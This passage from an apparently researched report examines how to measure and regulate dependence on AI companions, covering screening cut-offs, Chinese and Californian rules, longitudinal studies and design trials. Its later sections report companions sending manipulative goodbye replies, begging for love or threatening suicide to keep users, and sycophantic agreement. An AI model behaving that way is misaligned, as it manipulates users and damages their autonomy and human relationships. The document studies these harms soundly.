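The kind of product matters too, since users of role-play apps may answer as a character and users of general assistants may be thinking of a tool. Replika users in Manoli and colleagues' survey scored well above ChatGPT users, so a shared cut-off would flag far more of them. That would be a mistake if they only read the question differently and aren't harmed more often. Even when a scale means the same thing to both groups, its sensitivity and specificity may differ, so researchers have to check it against harm in each group separately. A service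 shouldn't use an adult cut-off on teenagers until someone has checked it against harm in teenagers.

### From research to restriction

A score has to meet the lowest standard when it is used for research on groups. A researcher comparing average overlap between two versions of a companion doesn't need a cut-off, and random errors in individual answers largely cancel out. The main danger is that the researcher will report "high overlap" in the results but call it "unhealthy" in the abstract.

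The next step up is a private prompt to the user, which could ask whether they want to try writing down their next decision before discussing it with their companion. A low predictive value is tolerable here, but it means most people who see the prompt won't need it, so it should be easy to dismiss, shouldn't mention addiction or illness, and shouldn't leave a label on the account. A separate trial should test whether prompts help, since Colin, for example, might well ask his companion what to make of the prompt.

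A clinician's interview costs more, and being invited to one can worry people. The two-step test might be good enough to decide whom to invite if its real error rates are close to the invented ones. Two in five of those invited would still be fine, so the clinician should first ask what the companion does for the person, then check for harm with measures that don't depend on the score. Anyone who asks for help should get the interview, whatever their score.

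Automatic restriction, such as locking an account or capping its hours, would need far stronger evidence than now exists. Among ten million users, the two-step test would flag about 142,500 people who are unharmed. Restriction might also hurt the people it is meant to protect, especially if they have little other support. And once users learned that choosing the sixth pair of circles could get their companion restricted, they would choose the third instead, and the score would no longer work because it depends on honest answers.

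ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew user-created agents shortly before China's new rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). As a screening decision, a blanket withdrawal has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, because it restricts every user, whether or not their relationship is harmful. CNA's *'Like my lover': Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions* (2026) described people parting from companions that some of them loved, and nobody had checked whether those relationships were harmful.

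### Early warning, labels and gaming the score

The argument for acting early on a high score is that a warning is less useful after the harm is done, for example once Colin has lost touch with his sister. He is also unlikely to look for help, because he doesn't feel lonely and likes the advice he gets. A question that takes a minute could start a conversation while his friendships are still easy to repair. Many people may need such a conversation. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. Agreeing with that statement is a more direct sign of harm than choosing a pair of circles, though some of those who agreed may have been describing a bad week.

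A high score can give early warning only if overlap rises before the harm occurs. If people usually turn to a companion after losing their friends, a high score will come too late to prevent that loss.

One reason not to label a harmless bond is that it can be valuable to the person. TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* takes its title from a therapist's comment on whether other countries should restrict companions as China has. If someone like Ruth were told that her closeness to an AI is a warning sign, she might become ashamed of a relationship that was doing her good, or stop mentioning it to friends. Manoli and colleagues found that some companion users already feel this shame, so a label could add to the harm it was supposed to detect. These objections apply much less to asking questions. A tester can ask Ruth whether she would like anything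 about the relationship to change without telling her that she scored too high.

If companies have to report the score or keep it low, they could tune the product to the score. A companion might avoid saying "we", or remind people that it is only a program shortly before the survey appears. Users would then choose less overlapping circles without changing how they use the companion. Colin, for example, would still ask it about coats. Kleinert and colleagues' experiment suggests that users' choice of circles would be easy to influence in this way. A company could also use the score to find its most attached users and sell them things.

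Both risks are smaller if an outside tester gives the test at times the company doesn't choose and doesn't share individual answers with the company. The tester should also measure users' contact with other people and their independent decisions. If overlap falls after a redesign but those outcomes stay the same, the redesign has improved only the company's score.

### What the law requires

China has come closest to legally requiring providers to measure dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft of its rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as a marked expansion from controlling content to addressing psychological harms such as addiction. Article 11 of the draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, and to intervene when users showed extreme emotion or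 addiction.

The final rules, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, no longer contain that general duty to assess. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's complete translation into Japanese, shows what remains:

- Article 8 forbids providers to cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.
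- Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of the risk of over-dependence, and forbids them to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.
- Article 18 requires a pop-up or similar notice when a provider finds that a user tends towards over-dependence or addiction. The notice has to remind the user that the content comes from AI.
- Article 18 also requires a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use.

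The rules don't name a questionnaire, define over-dependence or set a score at which it begins. The only number they attach to an individual's use is two hours. It applies to everyone, although the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reads as if it applied only to users who already show signs of dependence. Ruth would exceed two hours on a long evening, but Colin never would, because his questions take a minute each.

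A provider still needs some way to detect dependence so that it can show the notice that Article 18 requires, but it can choose the method and doesn't have to publish an error rate. Providers must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment must cover hours of use, users' ages and how the provider recognises users in extreme states, but levels of dependence aren't among the listed topics.

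The draft also told providers to limit or end the service for a user who presented a major safety risk, but the corresponding article in the final rules is about major risks in the service itself. That makes it a weaker basis for locking out someone with a high score. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, so an order to suspend the service would matter more to a large company than a fine.

More precise requirements may follow. In July an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute called for supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), a Chinese law article, objects that the rules use too simple a criterion for deciding who is vulnerable and proposes considering people's mental state. That change would make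 it much more important to have a validated measure, because a poor one would be more dangerous.

American laws concentrate on self-harm and on children. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Operators must also remind minors that the chatbot is AI and that they should take breaks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Injured people can sue under the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, so operators have a financial reason to look for harm.

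California's governor signed another law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* reports that it imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* adds that operators must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit. From 1 July 2027, operators must also assess new chatbots before release, according to a CalMatters digest of the bill. None of these duties is tied to a dependence scale or a cut-off score. An operator could use a scale in its risk assessment, but it would have to choose the scale and defend the choice to the auditor.

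New York's companion law, S-3008C, is also in force. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws and argues that the American approach leaves the shape of the relationship to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Such a law doesn't need a measure of dependence. Colin is an adult who has never mentioned hurting himself, so it wouldn't lead an operator to check on him. He has always known that his companion is an AI, but in China a provider that noticed his dependence would have to show him a message saying so.

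## Following users over time and through the loss of a companion

A single survey can't show whether overlap or harm came first. If the most merged users are also the most distressed, merging may have caused their distress, or distressed people may have leaned on a companion until it felt like part of them. Losing a job could also have caused both. Each explanation would produce the same correlation in a single survey, and more than one can be true. Stanford HAI, for example, warns that AI companionship could create a vicious circle.

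Researchers can learn more by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly, or by studying what happens to them when a companion disappears.

### Does overlap predict later harm?

Cross-lagged analysis uses repeated scores to test both directions at once. With monthly scores for overlap and harm, the model has two equations:

- April's harm = a × March's harm + b × March's overlap
- April's overlap = c × March's overlap + d × March's harm

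The first equation controls for harm in March, so b shows whether overlap predicts harm beyond what was already present. Suppose b is 0.2, and two users both score 4 out of 10 for harm in March. If one has an overlap of 6 and the other 3, the model predicts that the first will score 0.6 points higher for harm in April. The coefficient d shows whether troubled users go on to merge more. If b and d are both clearly above zero, merging and harm may reinforce each other.

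In the simple version of this analysis, a lasting difference between people can look like a causal effect. Someone who has been anxious since childhood may merge easily and suffer more every month without either causing the other. A better version compares each person with their own average, which requires at least three rounds of questions. It tests whether Colin does worse than usual in the month after his overlap is higher than usual.

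Inaccurate measures cause a different error. If the harm questionnaire misses some of the harm present in March, the model can't fully adjust for it, and overlap may seem to predict harm that was already there. Surveys four months apart may also miss the order of changes that happen within days. If a bad week quickly makes someone merge more, the surveys may show that distress and merging go together, but not that either predicts the other. Even a well-run analysis can't rule out that an event such as losing a job raised overlap first and distress later.

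### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the longest such study of AI companionship so far. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, at four-month intervals. They asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. They also measured how emotionally isolated people felt, using a single question, and social connection more broadly.

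Feeling isolated and using chatbots each predicted more of the other four months later. On the broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable trait, so any effect should appear first in feelings of isolation. She expects the changes to be "relatively subtle". Her explanation is plausible, but a single question is usually noisier than a longer scale, and noise can create a false effect in the way described above. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use appeared on both measures, so it is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

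*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey completed all four, so the results could be misleading if people whose loneliness changed were more likely to drop out. Only 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. The researchers also asked about major life events, which could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. The study measured how often people used chatbots but not how much they merged with them.

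### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Random assignment controls for hidden causes better than repeated surveys do, because chance decides who uses the companion. Guingrich and Graziano used it in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the 21-day trial that compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. Of the 183 participants, 155 completed the trial.

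The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but this rules out only fairly large effects. With about 78 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of around half a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one.

The one significant difference was that the Replika group had a stronger desire to connect after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not after three. This could be healthy, or it could mean that the chatbot had left people unsatisfied. The three questions asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support, or company "right now", without specifying human company.

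The trial also examined anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in something that isn't human. People who began with a stronger desire to connect saw Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human-like reported that it had affected their social lives more (0.52), mostly for the better, but their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health were no better or worse. They may have given the chatbot credit because they liked it. The trial randomly assigned who used Replika but not who saw it as human-like, so these correlations, like those in any survey, don't establish cause.

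Guingrich and Graziano didn't measure overlap, and anthropomorphism is a poor substitute for it because most people believe their neighbours are conscious without feeling that the neighbours are part of them. Few participants seem to have become attached. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had continued using it at all, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players.

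Neither study can therefore show whether merging leads to harm. Kirk and colleagues came closer in their UK trial, which collected weekly overlap ratings and found rising separation distress, but the trial lasted only four weeks.

### What break-ups do to the self

If a companion has become part of someone's self, losing it should change how they see themselves. Psychologists have already tested this idea on human couples. In *Who am I without you?* (2010), Slotter, Gardner and Finkel examined whether break-ups change the content of people's self-concepts and reduce their self-concept clarity. Live Science's *Breakups Cloud Sense of Self, Study Finds* describes how they did it:

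- Students who had been through a break-up reported whether they had changed things such as their appearance, activities, friends, plans or values. On average they reported moderate changes. Another group, still in relationships, imagined breaking up, and the more committed expected to change more.
- The researchers compared 76 online diaries. People writing about a break-up used words such as "confuse" and "uncertain" more often than people writing about other experiences.
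- The researchers followed 69 first-year students for six months, with questionnaires every other week. More than a third of their relationships ended, and those students were more distressed at the end of the study.

Self-concept clarity fell after break-ups, and the fall independently predicted distress. Some evidence suggests that the self-concept also shrinks. North by Northwestern's *Breaking up is hard to do* reports that people who had recently broken up used fewer distinct terms to describe themselves in their blogs' "About Me" sections. The six-month study is the best model for research on AI companions because its participants answered questions before they knew their relationships would end. The other designs relied on memory, imagination or comparisons between different people.

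Later work suggests that recovery matters as well as the initial loss. In *Facing a breakup*, Mason, Law and colleagues followed people for eight weeks and found that poorer recovery of the self-concept came before poorer well-being. In *With or without you?* (2018), a study of marital separation, judges rated how much of themselves people seemed to have lost. The ratings were related to distress even after the researchers accounted for people's own reports. A tester could use such judges to assess companion users who, like Colin, may not notice what they have lost.

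### When a company changes the companion

A company can change thousands of companions on one day, which gives researchers a natural experiment. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. A 2026 study by De Freitas and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* examined this change and, as a second case, ChatGPT's move to GPT-5.

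The circle ratings measured only closeness, so to measure mourning, the researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts by tone, main emotion, and any mention of loss or mental health. The posts came from the 30 days before and after each update. The figures below come from Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
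| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

These are percentages of posts, not of people. Users who were content may have had no reason to write, while upset users may have written several times a day, so the share of unhappy users probably rose by less than these percentages did. De Freitas also points out that the words in a post aren't a clinical assessment, and that people who post on Reddit aren't typical users. The rise could have been larger for Replika because its users had closer relationships with it, or because OpenAI had announced its update in advance and Replika's users had lost a romantic feature.

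The results are good evidence that some people mourn a changed companion, but weaker evidence of merging, because nobody matched users' overlap scores with their later posts. Users said that the chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else", which describes a change in the companion's identity, whereas merging predicts a change in the user's own. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), an update feels like a loss when so many of the companion's characteristic traits change that users no longer recognise it. This explanation doesn't involve merging, since Ruth could feel such a loss and remain quite sure of who she is.

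### Closures and retired models

Similar reactions have followed many other changes. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, removed features and new restrictions. They scored Reddit posts for signs of distress and totaled the scores for each day. They then used a model to estimate what each community's scores would have been without the disruption, based partly on trends in other communities, and compared these estimates with the actual scores.

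Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when a change took away more of what people used to maintain the relationship, and when the company gave less help with the transition.

The choice of disruptions probably makes the average effect look larger. Do and colleagues included a change only if it drew a documented negative reaction or cut off users' access completely, which leaves out changes that nobody minded. Comparing more and less severe disruptions is more informative, but the data still describe communities rather than individual users, so they can't show whether the most merged users suffered most.

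Studies of single cases describe users' experiences in more detail. Banks collected written answers from 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, around the time it closed. Many described the closure as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. They knew the companion wasn't a person but, according to Scientific American, told Banks that "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on 1,482 posts from people campaigning to keep GPT-4o, some of whom seemed to grieve as they would for a friend. People who join a campaign are likely to be among the most upset.

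*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of users whose companions had changed or disappeared, or who feared this would happen. Users reported sadness, anxiety, insomnia and a sense of isolation. Some tried to restore the old personality with new instructions, while others spent more time with people. The review found associations, not causes, and most accounts of severe distress came from users' online posts or interviews rather than standard clinical questionnaires. It calls for studies that follow people over time.

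### Grief is not a sign of enmeshment

Grief for a deleted companion wouldn't show that Ruth was enmeshed, since people grieve for good relationships too. Anxiety after an update is also ambiguous. According to Harvard D3, De Freitas thinks that attachment to a companion can become dysfunctional when the companion responds inconsistently, for instance because of an abrupt update. The company's decision may therefore have caused the insecurity that a tester finds afterwards. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that users' reactions also depended on how final they thought the ending was and how human they considered their companion.

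A lack of grief doesn't prove that someone is fine, either. Colin might move to another chatbot within the hour and hardly miss the old one, because he needs an answer about the coat and any agreeable system can give him one. He would look resilient on a grief questionnaire, so the tester would have to check whether he can decide anything before he finds a replacement.

A fall in self-concept clarity after a loss doesn't prove that merging was unhealthy, because clarity also fell among the students in the break-up research, who had been in ordinary relationships. Enmeshment differs from ordinary closeness in whether the person could form and hold a position before the loss, and in how well they recover afterwards. An interruption may be especially revealing for someone like Colin, whose clarity score could be high for as long as his companion keeps telling him who he is.

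### A schedule for repeated measurement

The following schedule would cover both ordinary use and a loss. It is a proposal that researchers would still need to try out.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the person starts using a companion, or as soon as possible afterwards | Overlap, the original differentiation inventory, self-concept clarity, loneliness and the four harms |
| Every month for a year | Overlap, the reworded fusion items, clarity and the four harms |
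| In the week before an interruption | The monthly questions, fondness for the companion, and a short written self-description |
| Two days and seven days into the interruption | Grief, clarity, a new self-description and the decision task |
| Two weeks and three months after it began | The same, plus whether the person has the companion back or has replaced it |

A year is a sensible minimum for following users, since Aalto University describes research in which emotional reliance deepened gradually. The monthly scores are suitable for a cross-lagged analysis, and they give the tester a recent score from before the loss if a company withdraws a companion without notice. Banks obtained ethics approval for the Soulmate study in about 24 hours, but a team that secures approval in advance won't have to rely on such a quick decision.

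Researchers should measure grief with its own questionnaire and could adapt the one examined in *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of the Break-up Distress Scale*. The paper describes withdrawing from other people as part of break-up distress. Withdrawal is also one of the four harms, so the tester should record it separately. People who haven't seen the overlap scores should count the distinct statements in the self-descriptions and note how many refer to the companion.

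A tester can also ask volunteers to spend a week without their companion. A random half would take the week off now and the rest a month later, so that any difference between the groups during the first week comes from the break. Volunteers should know the date in advance and be free to stop early, and nobody in a crisis should take part. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among more attached users. A planned week off will therefore probably affect people less than a sudden shutdown, and small changes during it are weak evidence of how they would cope with a permanent loss.

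Answering the questions may change the outcome. PsyPost (2015) describes a nine-week study in which people who completed more intensive tasks and measures after a break-up recovered better, apparently because reflecting on the relationship helped them work out who they were without it. Researchers should therefore question some companion users only at the beginning and end, to see whether monthly questions make a difference.

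### What would count against the merging account

Almost any account of these relationships would predict distress after a loss, so distress can't be used to test for merging. If merging is involved, then among users who were equally fond of their companions, those who reported more overlap beforehand should lose more clarity about themselves afterwards, and their self-descriptions should lose more content. If they don't, the circles were probably measuring fondness. If clarity falls just as much when people give up a favourite game for a week, the cause is probably the disruption to their routine.

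Testers can use the monthly scores to check whether merging does harm. If harm predicts later overlap but overlap doesn't predict later harm, then troubled people are merging more and the score is a late sign of trouble. That would count against using overlap as an early warning, though a high score could still help a tester find people who need help.

A negative result means little if the study is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between earlier overlap and the later fall in clarity, researchers would need nearly 200 people who had lost or given up a companion. They would also need a wide range of overlap scores. If nearly everyone chose the sixth or seventh pair of circles, as users recruited from a grieving online community might, there would be too few users with lower scores to compare them with.

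## Testing which design choices raise or lower merging

Following users over time can show whether overlap rises before harm, but to learn what a company should change, researchers have to assign people at random to different versions of a companion. Such experiments could test whether someone like Colin would still need help buying a coat if his companion had spoken less warmly, forgotten each conversation, or argued with him from the start. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but they have mostly measured how much people liked the AI, how attached they became, or how long they stayed, and have rarely reported overlap.

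### A trial with five strengths of relationship-seeking

In their four-week UK trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how much relationship-seeking behavior a model showed toward its user. They did this by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's activations (the values it computes while processing text). They chose this over written instructions to be friendly or formal because users can override such instructions in conversation.

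To make the vector, they had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers ran Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B at steering strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual. At positive strengths it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and acted personally invested in the user. At negative strengths it was cold and formal. In a separate study of 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength increased, with little loss of coherence. The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that relied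 on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model, at slightly stronger settings than in the trial, shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The 2,028 UK adults in the trial talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also assigned them at random to discuss either their personal lives or UK policy, and gave only half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than those within the main trial.

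### Falling liking and rising distress

Kirk and colleagues compared everyone who had a positive strength with everyone who had a negative one. The differences below are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Perceived understanding (feeling connected and understood) | +10.34 |
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | +6.04 |
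| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Reliance (wanting to discuss problems with the AI, or acting on what it said) | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

Attachment was highest at a strength of 0.5 rather than at 1, perhaps because a model that claims too much emotion puts people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, slightly closer to that peak than to neutral.

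At the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Separation distress rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with relationship-seeking models. The researchers describe this as liking and wanting diverging, as they can in addiction. But the rise came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, and almost anyone might be a little sad when a month-long routine ends. The faster rise with relationship-seeking models is therefore better evidence than the overall rise.

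The researchers also fitted trend lines for each person. In 23% of people, liking fell while distress rose, which they call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or roughly 25% of people instead of 21%. When the relationship-seeking model also discusses emotional topics, there is one extra case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% instead of 18%. However, the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts as a case. The 23% figure therefore doesn't show how many people became dependent.

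At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Of these participants, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. Participants who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 compared with 35.9). Saying goodbye takes time, so it is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it may just be good manners. Relationship-seeking models also didn't lead to more goodbyes overall, because many people with the coldest model said goodbye too.

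This attachment did not come with better health. After four weeks, emotional health was the same with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. Social health, which includes loneliness, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. People who had discussed their personal lives ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had debated policy.

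Participants also chose a pair of overlapping circles every week, but the paper's main results don't include their answers. The data are public, so other researchers could check how overlap changed. The closest measure in the main results is perceived understanding, which fell by 1.7 points a week while separation distress rose. If overlap also fell, a tester who used only the circles would have thought people were becoming less attached when losing the AI was starting to upset them more.

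### Warmth and agreement

The UK trial can't show which part of relationship-seeking made people more attached, because the vector changed several behaviours together. One was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of strengths. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a similar result from a study in *Nature*, in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

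A companion could be affectionate and still disagree, as Ruth's does, so researchers need to vary affection and agreement separately. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises two recent studies of sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in conflicts with others, and they say in their paper's title that it "promotes dependence". Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic AI over a longer period became less satisfied with human contact. These results suggest that agreement can damage relationships with other people, which matters more for Colin than whether his companion is affectionate.

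Agreement could raise or lower overlap. A companion that repeats Colin's opinions offers him little that is new, so self-expansion theory predicts less overlap. But the companion also seems more like him, and some people read the circles as a question about similarity, so he might report more overlap.

### Memory

Two large trials found little sign that memory makes a companion feel closer. In the UK trial, people noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory didn't change how much they liked it or how healthy they were. It did move their view of the AI about three points toward friend on a tool-to-friend scale, and it made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious to them. Relationship-seeking models seemed to remember more even when they had no memory, so a warm manner may create some of the same impression.

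Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did report self-other overlap. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model had no information about participants in one group, summaries of their earlier conversations in another, and a profile based on a long survey in a third. Average overlap was 4.16, 4.18 and 4.22 respectively. Given the margin of error, the groups are unlikely to differ by more than about a third of a step between one pair of circles and the next.

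In all three groups, overlap rose by about 0.15 a day, or 0.6 over the study. Repeated use is a plausible explanation, but there was no group that used the AI less often for comparison, and answering the same question every day could also change people's answers. Five days is also a short time for the AI's memory to matter. A companion with a record of two years of a user's arguments with his sister might be much harder to replace.

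Memory may have led people to disclose more without noticing. The number of personal disclosures in the conversation logs grew faster in the memory group, although its members didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than the others did. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### Voice and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 28-day ChatGPT trial that accompanied OpenAI's platform analysis. The researchers assigned 981 people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. At first, voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice.

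The trial randomly assigned who got a chatbot with a voice, but not how heavily people used it. Heavy use might have cancelled the benefit of a voice, or people who were becoming lonelier might have used the chatbot more. A company therefore can't assume from this trial that adding a voice makes its companion safer.

In the UK trial, the topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People who discussed their personal lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. Part of the difference probably comes from the reliance questions, which asked whether people had acted on the AI's advice, since a policy debate gives them little to act on. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics tended to be less emotionally dependent than those with open-ended conversations,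 though slightly lonelier. Although users mostly choose their own topics, a company decides whether its companion opens by asking how they feel.

### Bodies and augmented reality

A companion that seems to stand in the user's kitchen might feel more like part of their life than one that exists only as text on a phone. Chen, Zhan and Jin (*If I Can See You*, 2026) explored this with 17 people who already had a close relationship with an AI. For three weeks, participants photographed everyday moments when they used their companion or could imagine having it with them. The researchers then used AI to create pictures of how the companion might look in those places through mixed-reality glasses, and interviewed participants about the pictures.

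Participants expected a companion with a body to be more supportive but also more intrusive, and greater emotional dependence came up as a risk in the interviews. A fixed appearance would leave users less to imagine. Other people might notice a relationship that had been private, which could embarrass Ruth but might help Colin if a friend saw how often he asked for advice. Nobody in the study used such a companion, so the results only describe users' expectations and can't show whether a body increases overlap.

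### Messages that hold users back

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The paper's average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that had no manipulative replies.

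The researchers then tested such replies on people. In the first experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave whenever they liked.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (comparison) | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 3.60 | 98 |
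| Describes grabbing them by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Presses them for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that they are leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

The abstract reports up to 14 times more engagement, but even the most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer. Curiosity and anger helped explain why they stayed, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

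These results concern engagement, not merging. Participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so they had little reason to feel guilty about leaving it. Someone who loves their companion might react very differently to the line "I exist solely for you, remember?"

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do: AI Companions that Won't Let Their Users Go*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study can't show how common such behavior is, but a companion that acts this way puts its user in a position like that of Minuchin's enmeshed child. When a product simulates needs, a tester should therefore restore the questions about feeling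 responsible for the other's emotions, even though those questions fit most companions poorly.

### Choices meant to protect users

A companion that disagrees would give Colin practice in holding a position. None of the trials above assigned people to such a companion and then tested whether they could decide alone. In the experiments that PsyPost described, some chatbots questioned people's views, but the experiments measured how highly people thought of themselves. Akbulut and colleagues mention a study in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. This suggests that people weigh an AI's reasons when they see them, so a companion that explains its advice at least gives Colin reasons to evaluate.

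A companion that states its own views might also seem more like a person, which could increase attachment. Its disagreement could then reduce users' loss of self while raising their overlap scores, and a company that tracked only those scores would abandon a change that was helping.

Pointing users to other people is another common-sense idea. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test it, but they asked how comfortable people were seeking advice from others. After five days, people whose model had no personal information and people whose model remembered their conversations were less comfortable asking friends and experts than before. People whose model used the survey profile were not. The researchers suggest that this model seemed more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. This explanation is a guess worth testing, since only the difference for experts remained significant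 after correction for multiple tests.

Laws in China and California already require some reminders about time spent or taking breaks. The UK trial gives some reason to doubt that time limits are enough. Participants talked for at most ten minutes a day and had weekends off, yet their separation distress still rose. Everyone had the same schedule, so the trial didn't test the effect of breaks. Testing that would require varying the schedule at random and checking whether people used another chatbot during breaks.

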